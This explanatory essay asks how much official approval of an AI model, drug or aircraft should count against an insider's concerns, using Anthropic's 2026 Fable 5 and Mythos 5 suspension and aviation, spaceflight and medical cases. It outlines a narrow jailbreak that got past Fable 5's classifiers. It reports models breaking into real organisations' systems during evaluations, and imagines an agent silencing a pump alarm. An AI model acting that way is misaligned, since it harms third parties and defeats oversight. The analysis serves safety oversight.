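The engineer's manager could also point out that a government laboratory had tested the model before the executives approved the agent. That is a better reason for her to reconsider than his first reply, since government testers don't profit from the sale. But passing their tests is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have been less likely to pass.

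### Calculating the effect of an approval

Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which are unsafe. It approves 95% of the safe systems and 30% of the unsafe ones, or 855 safe systems and 30 unsafe ones. An approved system therefore has a 30 in 885 chance of being unsafe, or about 3.4%, compared with 10% before the review.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If p is the chance beforehand that a system is unsafe, u is the share of unsafe systems that pass, and s is the share of safe systems that pass, then:

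P(unsafe | approved) = pu / (pu + (1 − p)s)

The result depends on the ratio of u to s, not on how strict the approver is. An approver who passed only 5% of systems would still leave the chance at 10% if they passed safe and unsafe systems at the same rate.

Approval also leaves the chance that a system is unsafe unchanged when the hazard lies outside the tests. If unsafe systems pass 95% of the time, as safe ones do, then 95 of the 100 unsafe systems are approved along with 855 of the 900 safe ones, and an approved system still has a 10% chance of being unsafe. This can happen even if the approver carried out every test perfectly.

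Many approvals fall between these cases. Suppose 40 of the 100 unsafe systems are dangerous because criminals could use them for hacking, and the other 60 because they take harmful actions that nobody requested. The approver tests only for the hacking risk. At the same pass rates, 12 of the 40 and 57 of the 60 are approved. The chance that an approved system is unsafe falls only to about 7.5%, and most of the unsafe systems that are approved have the danger the approver didn't test for.

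An insider may also start from a higher estimate. If the engineer concludes from her logs that there is a 50% chance the agent is unsafe, approval from a separate review with the same pass rates as before (95% for safe agents and 30% for unsafe ones) should lower her estimate to 24%. That is much lower, but still gives her good reason to report. If the review didn't cover the pumps, her estimate should stay at 50%.

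All these rates are invented. Estimating real ones would take a long record of which models passed and what later went wrong with them.

### How an approval becomes narrow

An approval can lose its value as evidence in several ways:

- **Limited tests.** The approver looks for some hazards and not others.
- **Evidence chosen by the applicant.** The developer may decide which results the approver sees, or its own staff may do the checking, as Boeing's employees did for the American aviation regulator.
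- **A changed version or use.** After the review, the developer retrains the model, adjusts its safeguards or, as with the pumps, gives it a new task.
- **A short review.** Some faults take time to appear. If a fault shows up at random about once in 90 days of testing, a 90-day review has a 63% chance of catching it, and a 30-day review has a 28% chance. Testers can run many copies of a model at once, but that won't help with a fault that appears only after long use.
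- **Political or commercial pressure.** Executives who sign off their own company's release face it most directly, but government testers can face it too.

In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), two former officials described such pressure on CAISI, the main American testing unit. They said CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

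### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government made several decisions about two Anthropic models in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

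Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff tried to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Together they spent thousands of hours trying, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic gave only the combined hours, so the government's share is unknown.

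Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic (Jacobs, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*), so it had a financial reason to keep quiet about the problem.

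On the afternoon of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The order was an export control, a rule that limits which foreigners may receive a technology. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

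### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that the bypass was too minor to justify it. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. When Anthropic later tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

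The company's explanation depends on its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless material. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and says that Amazon's technique got through only requests within that margin. If so, the technique showed that the classifiers could miss requests they were set to block, but not that Fable 5 would help with a serious attack.

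This is a strong argument, because the danger of releasing a model depends on what it lets attackers do that they couldn't do already. But the comparison came from Anthropic, whose product was off the market. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had nothing to compare with Anthropic's account.

Anthropic also objected to the standard. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, almost nobody could release a new one. Finally, it objected to the procedure. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that Congress has set out in law and that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. By the time of its statement on 12 June, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence.

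### The clearance

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the clearance after two weeks of negotiations, and it covered only trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*).

Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials were relying on the users rather than the safeguards. The decision also shows how much an approval can depend on use, since clearing the model for vetted defenders was no reason to think it safe for the public.

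The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Commerce Department said it had worked to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

That figure applies to one technique, so nobody can work out from it how often a different technique would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic adds that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

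### What CAISI examined

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If accurate, this is real evidence that Fable 5 is hard to misuse for hacking, because testers with the relevant skills tried to break the safeguards. But this is the company's summary of the findings, and it doesn't include how many techniques CAISI tried, how often they worked, or whether any tester disagreed.

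CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its safety reports, the Associated Press reported. By contrast, federal researchers crash-test cars and share the data with the public.

No published document on the June clearance says that CAISI examined:

- whether the models would attack other systems without anyone asking them to;
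- how they would behave inside a customer's product, such as software that controls pumps;
- how Anthropic's own staff use them.

CAISI may have looked at some of these privately. But an insider who is worried about one of them can't assume the clearance addressed it unless someone confirms that CAISI looked at it.

CAISI also couldn't have tested later versions in June. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with adjusted safety measures on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 was out by mid-November, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI #195*. Anthropic has promised the government expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. That promise might not cover an update that weakened a safeguard without making the model more capable.

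### Later findings about Mythos 5

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that several models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in August raised further concerns about Mythos 5.

The public account of CAISI's June clearance concerns misuse, meaning whether someone who wanted help with hacking could get past Fable 5's safeguards. But a model can also break into a real company during a badly set up test without anyone intending it. CAISI could have judged every safeguard correctly and still have had no evidence about this danger, so the break-ins don't show that it was wrong.

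The findings are a more serious problem for the clearance of Mythos 5. Limiting its use to approved organisations is a sensible protection against malicious users, but it doesn't stop the model from doing more than a well-meaning user asked. A hospital's security team could ask it to test one server and find that it had entered another company's network.

They matter for Fable 5 too, because it has the same underlying model. Fable 5's safeguards may offer some protection, since the classifiers check the model's answers as well as users' requests and might catch an attack that no user requested. But trying to trick the model in conversation is a poor test of what it would do during a long task with access to other software.

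Suppose an Anthropic employee had worried in early July that Mythos 5 might attack systems outside a test. The government had just cleared the model, but that would not have resolved her concern, because the government had decided a different question.

### When a prohibition is wrong

The approver in the first calculation also refuses 45 safe systems along with 70 unsafe ones, so about 39% of its refusals are wrong. A stricter approver might approve only 10% of unsafe systems and 70% of safe ones. Fewer than 2% of the systems it approved would be unsafe, but three-quarters of its refusals would be wrong. The stricter approver is the better choice if an unsafe system could kill thousands of people, and probably the worse one if the worst an unsafe system could do is give bad restaurant advice.

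If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, the June directive was a mistaken prohibition. It took a tool away from people defending computer systems, though attackers could get the same help from other models. The government could reply that it had learned of a bypass in an unusually powerful model and needed time to check it, and that the controls lasted only 18 days. The new classifier improved protection against one technique, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

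Some people suspect that politics can affect these decisions. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company sued to overturn the label. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order giving officials a say in which companies get early access to powerful models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such moves could let the government punish companies in conflict with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. There is no public evidence that politics decided the June case, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the reasons have not been published.

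A shared standard would help with both kinds of mistake. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposes to score a jailbreak on four points:

1. how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to use;
4. how easily someone could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point. The companies drafting the standard also sell the models it would apply to, so a government would have reason to check their scores.

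### Who can approve a model before release?

The current American arrangement is based on Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order allows a developer to ask the government whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

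A model gets the label because it is capable, so the label doesn't mean that the model passed or failed a safety test. A manager who says that the government has assessed a model may mean only that the NSA found it good at hacking. The order also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

The testing framework that the White House finished in August covers hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House kept the document secret and didn't disclose the measures it would use or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

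Researchers have criticised both the secrecy and the scope of the assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes having independent research centres with security clearance do the assessments and leaving the final decision to federal agencies. Outside experts could then check the tests without publishing them, but the public would still have to trust the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that risks could go unnoticed if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short.

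Participation may be less voluntary than it sounds. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says the order falls short of mandatory approval but appears intended to produce a similar result through voluntary participation. Since June, any company that considers declining also knows that the Commerce Department can restrict a model within days of its launch.

Binding rules would have to come from Congress (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). In late September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked it, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026).

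No American official has a general power to approve an AI model before release. The Commerce Department could "approve" Fable 5 in June only because it had restricted the model first, and its directive covered foreign nationals and didn't forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. When an employer says the government approved a model, it will usually mean that officials tested it and didn't object, or that they withdrew an objection.

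Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the administration, and on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also promised to announce how they would make sure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those controls would address the danger that the Mythos 5 break-ins revealed, which the public account of the June clearance doesn't mention. But each company will hire its own auditor, so an insider would still need to know what the auditor was allowed to see.

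## What happened when insiders disputed approvals in aviation, spaceflight and medicine?

Government testing of AI models is so new that nobody knows how most of the approvals will turn out. Aviation, spaceflight and medicine have longer records, and after some of their worst failures, investigators read the memos, questioned the people who had signed off, and worked out who had known what. In three of the four cases below, people died after insiders had raised concerns about a product or a launch. In the fourth, the regulator heard the insider's complaint, authorised the product anyway, and gave it full approval the following year.

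### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first model of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had derived the MAX from a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, so the agency amended the existing certificate instead of assessing the MAX as a wholly new design.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the plane was meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that failed, the software could force down the nose of a plane that was flying normally, then do so again after the pilots had pulled it up.

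Boeing's own employees did much of the 737 MAX certification work on the FAA's behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, presents the findings of an 18-month congressional investigation. The main factors it blamed included "conflicted representation" and a "culture of concealment", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

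Boeing first described MCAS as software that would act only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and gave it more control over the tail. Some FAA engineers knew about the change, but the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials, though a jury later acquitted the only one charged. The lawyer for the victims' families argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes.

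In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In mid-2018, factory manager Ed Pierson urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but production continued. Boeing inadequately addressed or dismissed its employees' concerns about MCAS, according to the congressional findings that AirInsight (2020) summarised.

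On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA told pilots how to respond if it happened again, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, the agency's risk analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA judged that its warning to pilots would keep the risk acceptable until the new software was ready. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

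By December the FAA knew what MCAS could do, so ignorance explains the original certification better than it explains the decision to keep the plane in service. But Boeing still hadn't told the agency that, years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had found the outcome "catastrophic". The FAA was relying on airline pilots to respond faster.

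Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw two fatal crashes of a compliant plane within five months as clear evidence that the regulatory system itself needed repair.

Boeing no longer faces a criminal charge over the crashes. Prosecutors charged it in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to go to trial if it paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. In 2024, they decided that it had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In November 2025, he let the Justice Department drop the charge under an agreement that Boeing would put about $1.1 billion toward fines, compensation and safety, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Prosecutors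 had argued that a jury might acquit the company.

O'Connor thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). He approved the dismissal anyway, because case law didn't let him block it merely because he disagreed about the public interest. An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026. In May, Boeing and the government told the full court that it didn't need to revisit that ruling (Chiem, *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA*, 2026).

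### The Challenger launch

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings to stop hot gas escaping through the joints. On several flights, the gas damaged the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally "treated it as an acceptable flight risk".

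Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in July 1985 that without immediate action they were "in jeopardy of losing a flight", according to his memo at the Online Ethics Center. The worst damage he had seen to the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints came from the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C). Rubber stiffens in the cold, so the rings would close a gap more slowly.

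Forecasters expected a freezing night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986. In a teleconference on the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. NASA's booster managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. Its general manager, Jerry Mason, pressed for a launch and told the head of engineering to think like a manager. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' continued objections, and a vice president, Joe Kilminster, signed the new recommendation.

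Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster project, had refused to sign. He told NASA that it couldn't fly the motors outside the temperature range they had qualified for. His objection was about the scope of an earlier approval, much like the engineer's objection to using an agent on the pumps after the executives had approved it for reading sensors.

The engineers couldn't prove that the cold would destroy the seals. Their discussion that night focused on flights that had come back with damaged rings. One of those had launched at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. Including the undamaged flights would have made the pattern much clearer. Among the 23 earlier flights whose boosters engineers had been able to inspect, all four that launched with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged rings, compared with only three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had no effect, the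 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250.

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a launch was safe. That night, as Boisjoly saw it, NASA wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, and the engineers had only a few hours to provide it.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Seals in a joint of the right-hand booster had failed, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle had contributed.

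The NASA managers on the call had heard the engineers' evidence, but they didn't make the final decision to launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made it didn't know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's original written advice, or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they very probably would not have launched if they had known all the facts.

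The engineers had told their own managers and NASA's, but none had taken the objection directly to the officials with the final say. The rule in the National Society of Professional Engineers' code about notifying another appropriate authority describes almost exactly this situation. Following it is a lot to expect of people who have just lost a late-night argument with their employer. One of the engineers, Bob Ebeling, said ten years later that he should have done more.

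### Vioxx

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A Merck study completed before the approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack at a low dose, according to *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (Graham, 2004). The label did not mention heart attacks. Graham, the associate director for science in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, gave this account to the Senate after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

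In 2000, another Merck trial found five times as many heart attacks among people taking high-dose Vioxx as among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said Vioxx was safe and naproxen had protected the comparison group. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. About 18 months after the results came out, the FDA added the heart risk to the label, outside the "Warnings" section, and left the high dose on sale.

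Graham spent nearly three years on a study with the health provider Kaiser Permanente. The study used the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took its competitor Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, high-dose Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death 3.7 times, and low-dose Vioxx 1.5 times. Graham concluded that nobody should take the high dose.

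Graham testified that his managers pressed him to change his conclusions and threatened to stop him from presenting the study at a conference. The head of the office that had approved Vioxx suggested the change because the FDA wasn't considering a warning against the high dose. At a meeting on 22 September 2004, a senior manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck took Vioxx off the market eight days later, after its own trial showed a doubled risk of heart attack and stroke, as PBS reported.

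Graham gave the Senate two estimates of the harm from Vioxx. From the Kaiser study he calculated nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. When he applied the risks from two of Merck's trials instead, he got 88,000 to 139,000 cases, of which he thought 30–40% had been fatal, or about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. The Kaiser estimate is lower partly because the study compared Vioxx with Celebrex, so it counts only the harm beyond any that Celebrex caused.

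FDA officials defended their record on the day Graham testified, according to HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004). They had a reasonable scientific argument for caution about the Kaiser study, because doctors had chosen which patients got Vioxx, and those patients might have had weaker hearts to begin with. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning patients to the drug by chance. But the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that two professors who reviewed company and FDA documents for the Senate generally agreed with Graham's criticisms.

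Graham also objected that the FDA treated a drug on the market as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't, which was often impossible without an enormous study. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a heart attack each year and a drug doubles the rate. In a one-year trial with 2,000 people on the drug and 2,000 on a placebo, an average of four people on the drug and two on the placebo would have heart attacks. There would be a statistically significant difference, by the usual threshold, in fewer than one in ten such trials. If a million people took the drug, it would cause 1,000 extra heart attacks a year.

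The office that approved Vioxx also decided whether to restrict it later. Graham thought this made its staff reluctant to admit a mistake. The engineer could face the same problem when she takes her July logs to the executives who signed in March.

### Brook Jackson and the Pfizer vaccine trial

Brook Jackson joined Ventavia Research Group, which ran three of the more than 160 sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, on 8 September 2020. She was a regional director, and her job included quality assurance. According to a district court order reproduced in FindLaw's *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, she alleged that staff had falsified data, enrolled ineligible people, failed to get proper consent, and monitored participants poorly after their injections. She also alleged that they had failed to preserve "blinding", which keeps people from knowing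 who got the vaccine and who got the placebo.

Jackson complained to her managers almost daily. On 17 September she recommended that Ventavia stop enrolling people, and it paused enrolment that day. On 25 September she called the FDA's hotline. Ventavia fired her the same day, telling her she was "not a good fit", and resumed enrolment on the next business day.

The FDA contacted Jackson soon afterwards and spoke to her for several hours. The court's order doesn't record how far the agency then checked her account. In November, Pfizer announced that the vaccine was 95% effective, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 11 December. In August 2021 the agency gave it full approval for people aged 16 and over. The government later told the court that when the FDA first authorised the vaccine, it already knew about the violations Jackson said she saw at Ventavia.

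The FDA could have believed everything Jackson said about the three sites and still thought the vaccine worked. Pfizer counted 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, and the two groups were about the same size. Three sites of average size would have had about three of these cases. If all three were vaccinated people whom staff had wrongly recorded as receiving the placebo, the true count would be 159 to 11, and the vaccine would be 93% effective. If the sites were four times the average size and all 13 of their cases were misrecorded in the same way, it would still be about 86% effective.

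That calculation doesn't account for side effects that staff failed to record. It also doesn't help if other sites had the same failings, which Jackson couldn't see but the FDA could have checked. And poor monitoring could have endangered people at Ventavia's sites even if the overall result was right.

Jackson sued Ventavia, Pfizer and the firm that managed the trial under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. She claimed that the FDA would never have authorised the vaccine if it had known about the misconduct. The government declined to join the case, then asked the court to end it, arguing that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy, and that the lawsuit would burden its agencies. On 13 November 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research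 Group* (Willett, 2026). The claims belonged to the government, so it could end the suit over Jackson's objection. Continued government approval can weaken a fraud claim, but this ruling didn't depend on that.

Jackson's separate claim over her dismissal failed for a different reason. Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, explains that the False Claims Act protects people who try to expose fraud against the government. Jackson had reported dangers to participants and breaches of the trial's rules, but hadn't linked them to false claims for government money. She also hadn't alleged that Ventavia knew about her call to the FDA when it fired her. The judges called the timing "suspicious" but said it couldn't make up for these omissions. A Texas retaliation law might have suited her complaint better, but the lower court declined to decide her claim under that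 law after dismissing the federal ones.

No court ruled on whether Jackson's account of the trial was true. The appeals court settled a procedural dispute (pressecop24, *New Orleans*, 2026). Its formal order isn't due until 4 January 2027, so she could still ask for a rehearing.

### Missing evidence or a different judgment?

The four cases involve at least six decisions, because the people who approved the 737 MAX and the Challenger launch didn't all know the same things at the same time.

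| Decision | What the approver lacked | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| FAA certifies the 737 MAX, 2017 | Its training officials didn't know that MCAS acted at low speeds | Boeing's earlier description of MCAS |
| FAA keeps the MAX flying after the first crash | The test pilot's ten-second simulator result | Its own projection of about 15 crashes |
| NASA's booster managers accept Thiokol's reversal | Little that the engineers knew | The engineers' evidence and advice |
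| NASA's senior officials launch Challenger | The O-ring history, the original advice and the continuing dissent | Thiokol managers' approval, as passed up to them |
| FDA keeps high-dose Vioxx on sale, August–September 2004 | The result of Merck's final trial, which Graham lacked too | The earlier trials and Graham's study |
| FDA authorises the Pfizer vaccine | Possibly Jackson's photographs and other details | Jackson's account, and results from the whole trial |

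Graham and the FDA's managers disagreed over evidence that both sides had, as did Thiokol's engineers and the NASA managers on the call. Both disputes were largely about who had to prove what, and more data might not have changed anyone's mind.

By contrast, NASA's senior officials and the FAA's training officials needed facts that other people already had. In both cases, managers or company staff with an interest in going ahead didn't pass those facts on. An insider therefore can't assume that an approver has seen her evidence just because she told her manager. The engineer at the water company would need to hear from the executives that they had read the July logs.

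The vaccine case is the only one of the four in which the approver clearly knew much more than the insider. Jackson had spent less than three weeks at the company. She knew things about its sites that Pfizer's summary results couldn't show, but once she had told the FDA, it had her account as well as data from tens of thousands of participants. Deference to the approver is most reasonable in this situation, and would be more so if the FDA had published what it did to check her claims.

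### Why disasters make dissenters look right

Three of these cases are famous because something went terribly wrong. People forget mistaken objections to a launch or a drug as easily as they forget mistaken warnings at AI companies.

Suppose officials approved 1,000 launches, and 20 ended in disaster. Insiders had objected to 15 of those 20 and to 150 of the 980 that went well. An investigator who studies only the disasters will find that insiders had warned about three-quarters of them, and that every one of those warnings was correct. But insiders objected to 165 launches in all, and only 15 of those, or about 9%, ended in disaster. An approver who has just received a warning needs to know how often warnings are followed by disaster, which the investigator can't learn from the disasters alone.

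Studying only disasters leaves out the objections that were not followed by an accident. Thiokol's engineers had nearly the same problem with their O-ring charts, which showed only the damaged flights and so hid the effect of temperature.

Investigators also search much harder after a disaster. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records about the 737 MAX. A search of that size would probably turn up a worried email about almost any large aircraft, even a safe one. Once the cause is known, a vague or unrelated warning can look like a prediction. The 2015 question about a single sensor identified the flaw that later killed people, whereas Pierson's complaint about tired factory workers, though serious, wasn't a warning about MCAS.

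Five shuttle missions launched and returned safely between Boisjoly's memo and the loss of Challenger. A manager counting failed predictions in early January 1986 might have considered him an alarmist. But the safe flights didn't refute him, because he had warned of a risk and hadn't said which flight would fail.

Objections that are usually wrong can still be worth acting on. In the example, 9% of the launches that drew an objection ended in disaster, compared with 0.6% (5 in 835) of those that didn't. If a delay costs $10 million and would prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, it makes sense to delay after every objection, because the expected loss from launching is about $91 million. Without an objection, the expected loss is only about $6 million, so it makes sense to launch.

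Graham told the Senate that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs and that only two remained on the market. That is an impressive record, but he compiled it himself and counted generously. The ten drugs he named as withdrawn include an antibiotic that the FDA had restricted only for outpatients and Lotronex, a bowel drug that it had allowed back on sale with restrictions. A withdrawal also shows that others came to agree with Graham, whether or not he persuaded them, but it doesn't quite show that the drug did more harm than good.

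Jackson's allegations, by contrast, have been neither proven nor disproven, because no disaster followed to prompt a public inquiry and her lawsuit ended before she could demand the companies' records. Most disputes between an insider and an approver probably end this way.

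## Does official approval protect the developer in court after harm?

People injured by a product often get further in court than Brook Jackson did, and the maker may then argue that a regulator had approved the product. In the United States, this argument usually helps the maker but doesn't win the case by itself. It can win the case if Congress has blocked such lawsuits or if the government chose the design that caused the harm.

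Suppose a water main bursts after the agent silences an alarm, and a man whose house floods sues the engineer's company. His claim falls under tort law, which governs compensation for harm and in the United States is mostly state law. To prove negligence, he has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the flood.

### Why following the rules isn't a complete defence

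Breaking a safety rule counts heavily against a defendant. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, someone who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. If state law required a working pressure alarm to protect nearby homes, the homeowner would only have to show that the agent silenced the alarm and that this caused the flood. The company might have an excuse if, for example, obeying the law would have put people in greater danger.

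Following a safety rule helps a defendant much less. Under section 288C of the previous Restatement and section 16 of the current one, a jury may treat compliance as evidence of care but can still find the company negligent if a reasonable company would have taken further precautions. Under section 16, however, the jury can't find a company negligent for omitting a precaution that would have broken the law.

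One reason to treat the two differently is that safety rules usually set a minimum. Rules also go out of date, and a standard for pump alarms may have taken effect before anyone thought of letting an AI agent silence them. A regulator can also make a bad decision because it relied on poor information, as the FAA found with the 737 MAX.

Companies have a reasonable argument for giving official approval more weight. A regulator can compare a product's benefits to everyone with its risks, while a jury sees one badly injured person, and different juries may demand different precautions. The argument is strongest when the regulator has considered the danger in dispute. It doesn't apply to the approval that the engineer's executives gave in March, which wasn't compliance with any statute. At most, their approval is evidence that the company took care over sensor readings.

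### When approval blocks a lawsuit

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an injury from a drug whose label the FDA had approved. A physician assistant treating Diana Levine for a migraine injected her with Wyeth's antinausea drug Phenergan. The injection was meant for a vein, but the drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. Giving the drug by drip would have almost eliminated the risk. The label warned about gangrene but gave no specific warning about the method the assistant used.

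The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that it didn't prove the warnings were adequate. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the judge reduced because the clinic had already settled. Wyeth argued that federal law pre-empted, or overrode, the state law her claim relied on.

The Supreme Court rejected Wyeth's argument by six votes to three. FDA regulations let Wyeth strengthen its warning without waiting for permission, and no evidence showed that the agency would have refused the change. The trial court had found records of at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s, yet the FDA had paid "no more than passing attention" to warning against this kind of injection.

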